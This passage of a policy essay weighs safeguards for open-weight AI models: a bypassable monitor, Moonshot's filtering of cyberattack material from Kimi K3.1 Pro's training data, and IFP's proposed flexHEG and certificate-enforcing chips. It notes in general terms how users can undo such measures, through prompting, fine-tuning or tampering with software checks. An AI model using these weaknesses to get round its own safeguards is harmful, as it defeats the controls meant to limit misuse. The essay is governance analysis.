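The European code requires safeguards to suit the way a developer releases its model. A monitor that users can leave out would be hard to defend as the main protection for a dangerous open-weight model. Filtering the training data and not releasing the weights at first, two of the code's other examples, fit better.

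The Chinese developer Moonshot tried the first of these with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

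The small effect is not surprising, because a model that understands how software works can often work out how it fails. Filtering should do more where the danger depends on particular facts that are hard to deduce, as with some weapons. Users can't turn the filter off, as they can a monitor, but those who have the missing material can put it in the prompt or fine-tune the model on it. If the filter let something dangerous through, Moonshot can't patch the copies that people have already downloaded. Filtering also withholds the knowledge from defenders, whereas a monitor can block one customer and allow another.

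### Enforcing safeguards on the chip

Another response is to build enforcement into chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes a three-year, roughly $30 million research programme to develop flexHEG chips, which would let owners prove how they use the chips without revealing weights or private data. Proving that a model has particular safeguards is one of the more ambitious goals. IFP argues that software alone won't be enough, because cryptographic proofs are still far too expensive for AI and there are many cheap ways to tamper with other software checks.

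IFP suggests exporting such chips together with models that run only on them, so that the safeguards stay in place wherever the model is used. This could work for a closed model that a developer wants to sell abroad. It would not solve the problem of open-weight models, because not everyone could download and run a model that needs approved chips.

Under a stricter design, every new chip would load only models with a safety certificate. Someone would have to decide which models qualify, although no test can establish that a model is safe. Researchers and small companies constantly fine-tune open-weight models for harmless purposes, and each altered version would need a new certificate or an exemption. Whoever issued the certificates would have great power over which models people could use. Chip makers also have little commercial reason to restrict what their customers run.

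A certificate would not stop misuse of an approved model, either. To prevent misuse, the chip would have to run a monitor on its owner's conversations and install every patch, which many owners would regard as surveillance. Neither certified chips nor filtered training data would affect the unfiltered models that people have already downloaded and can run on the chips they own.
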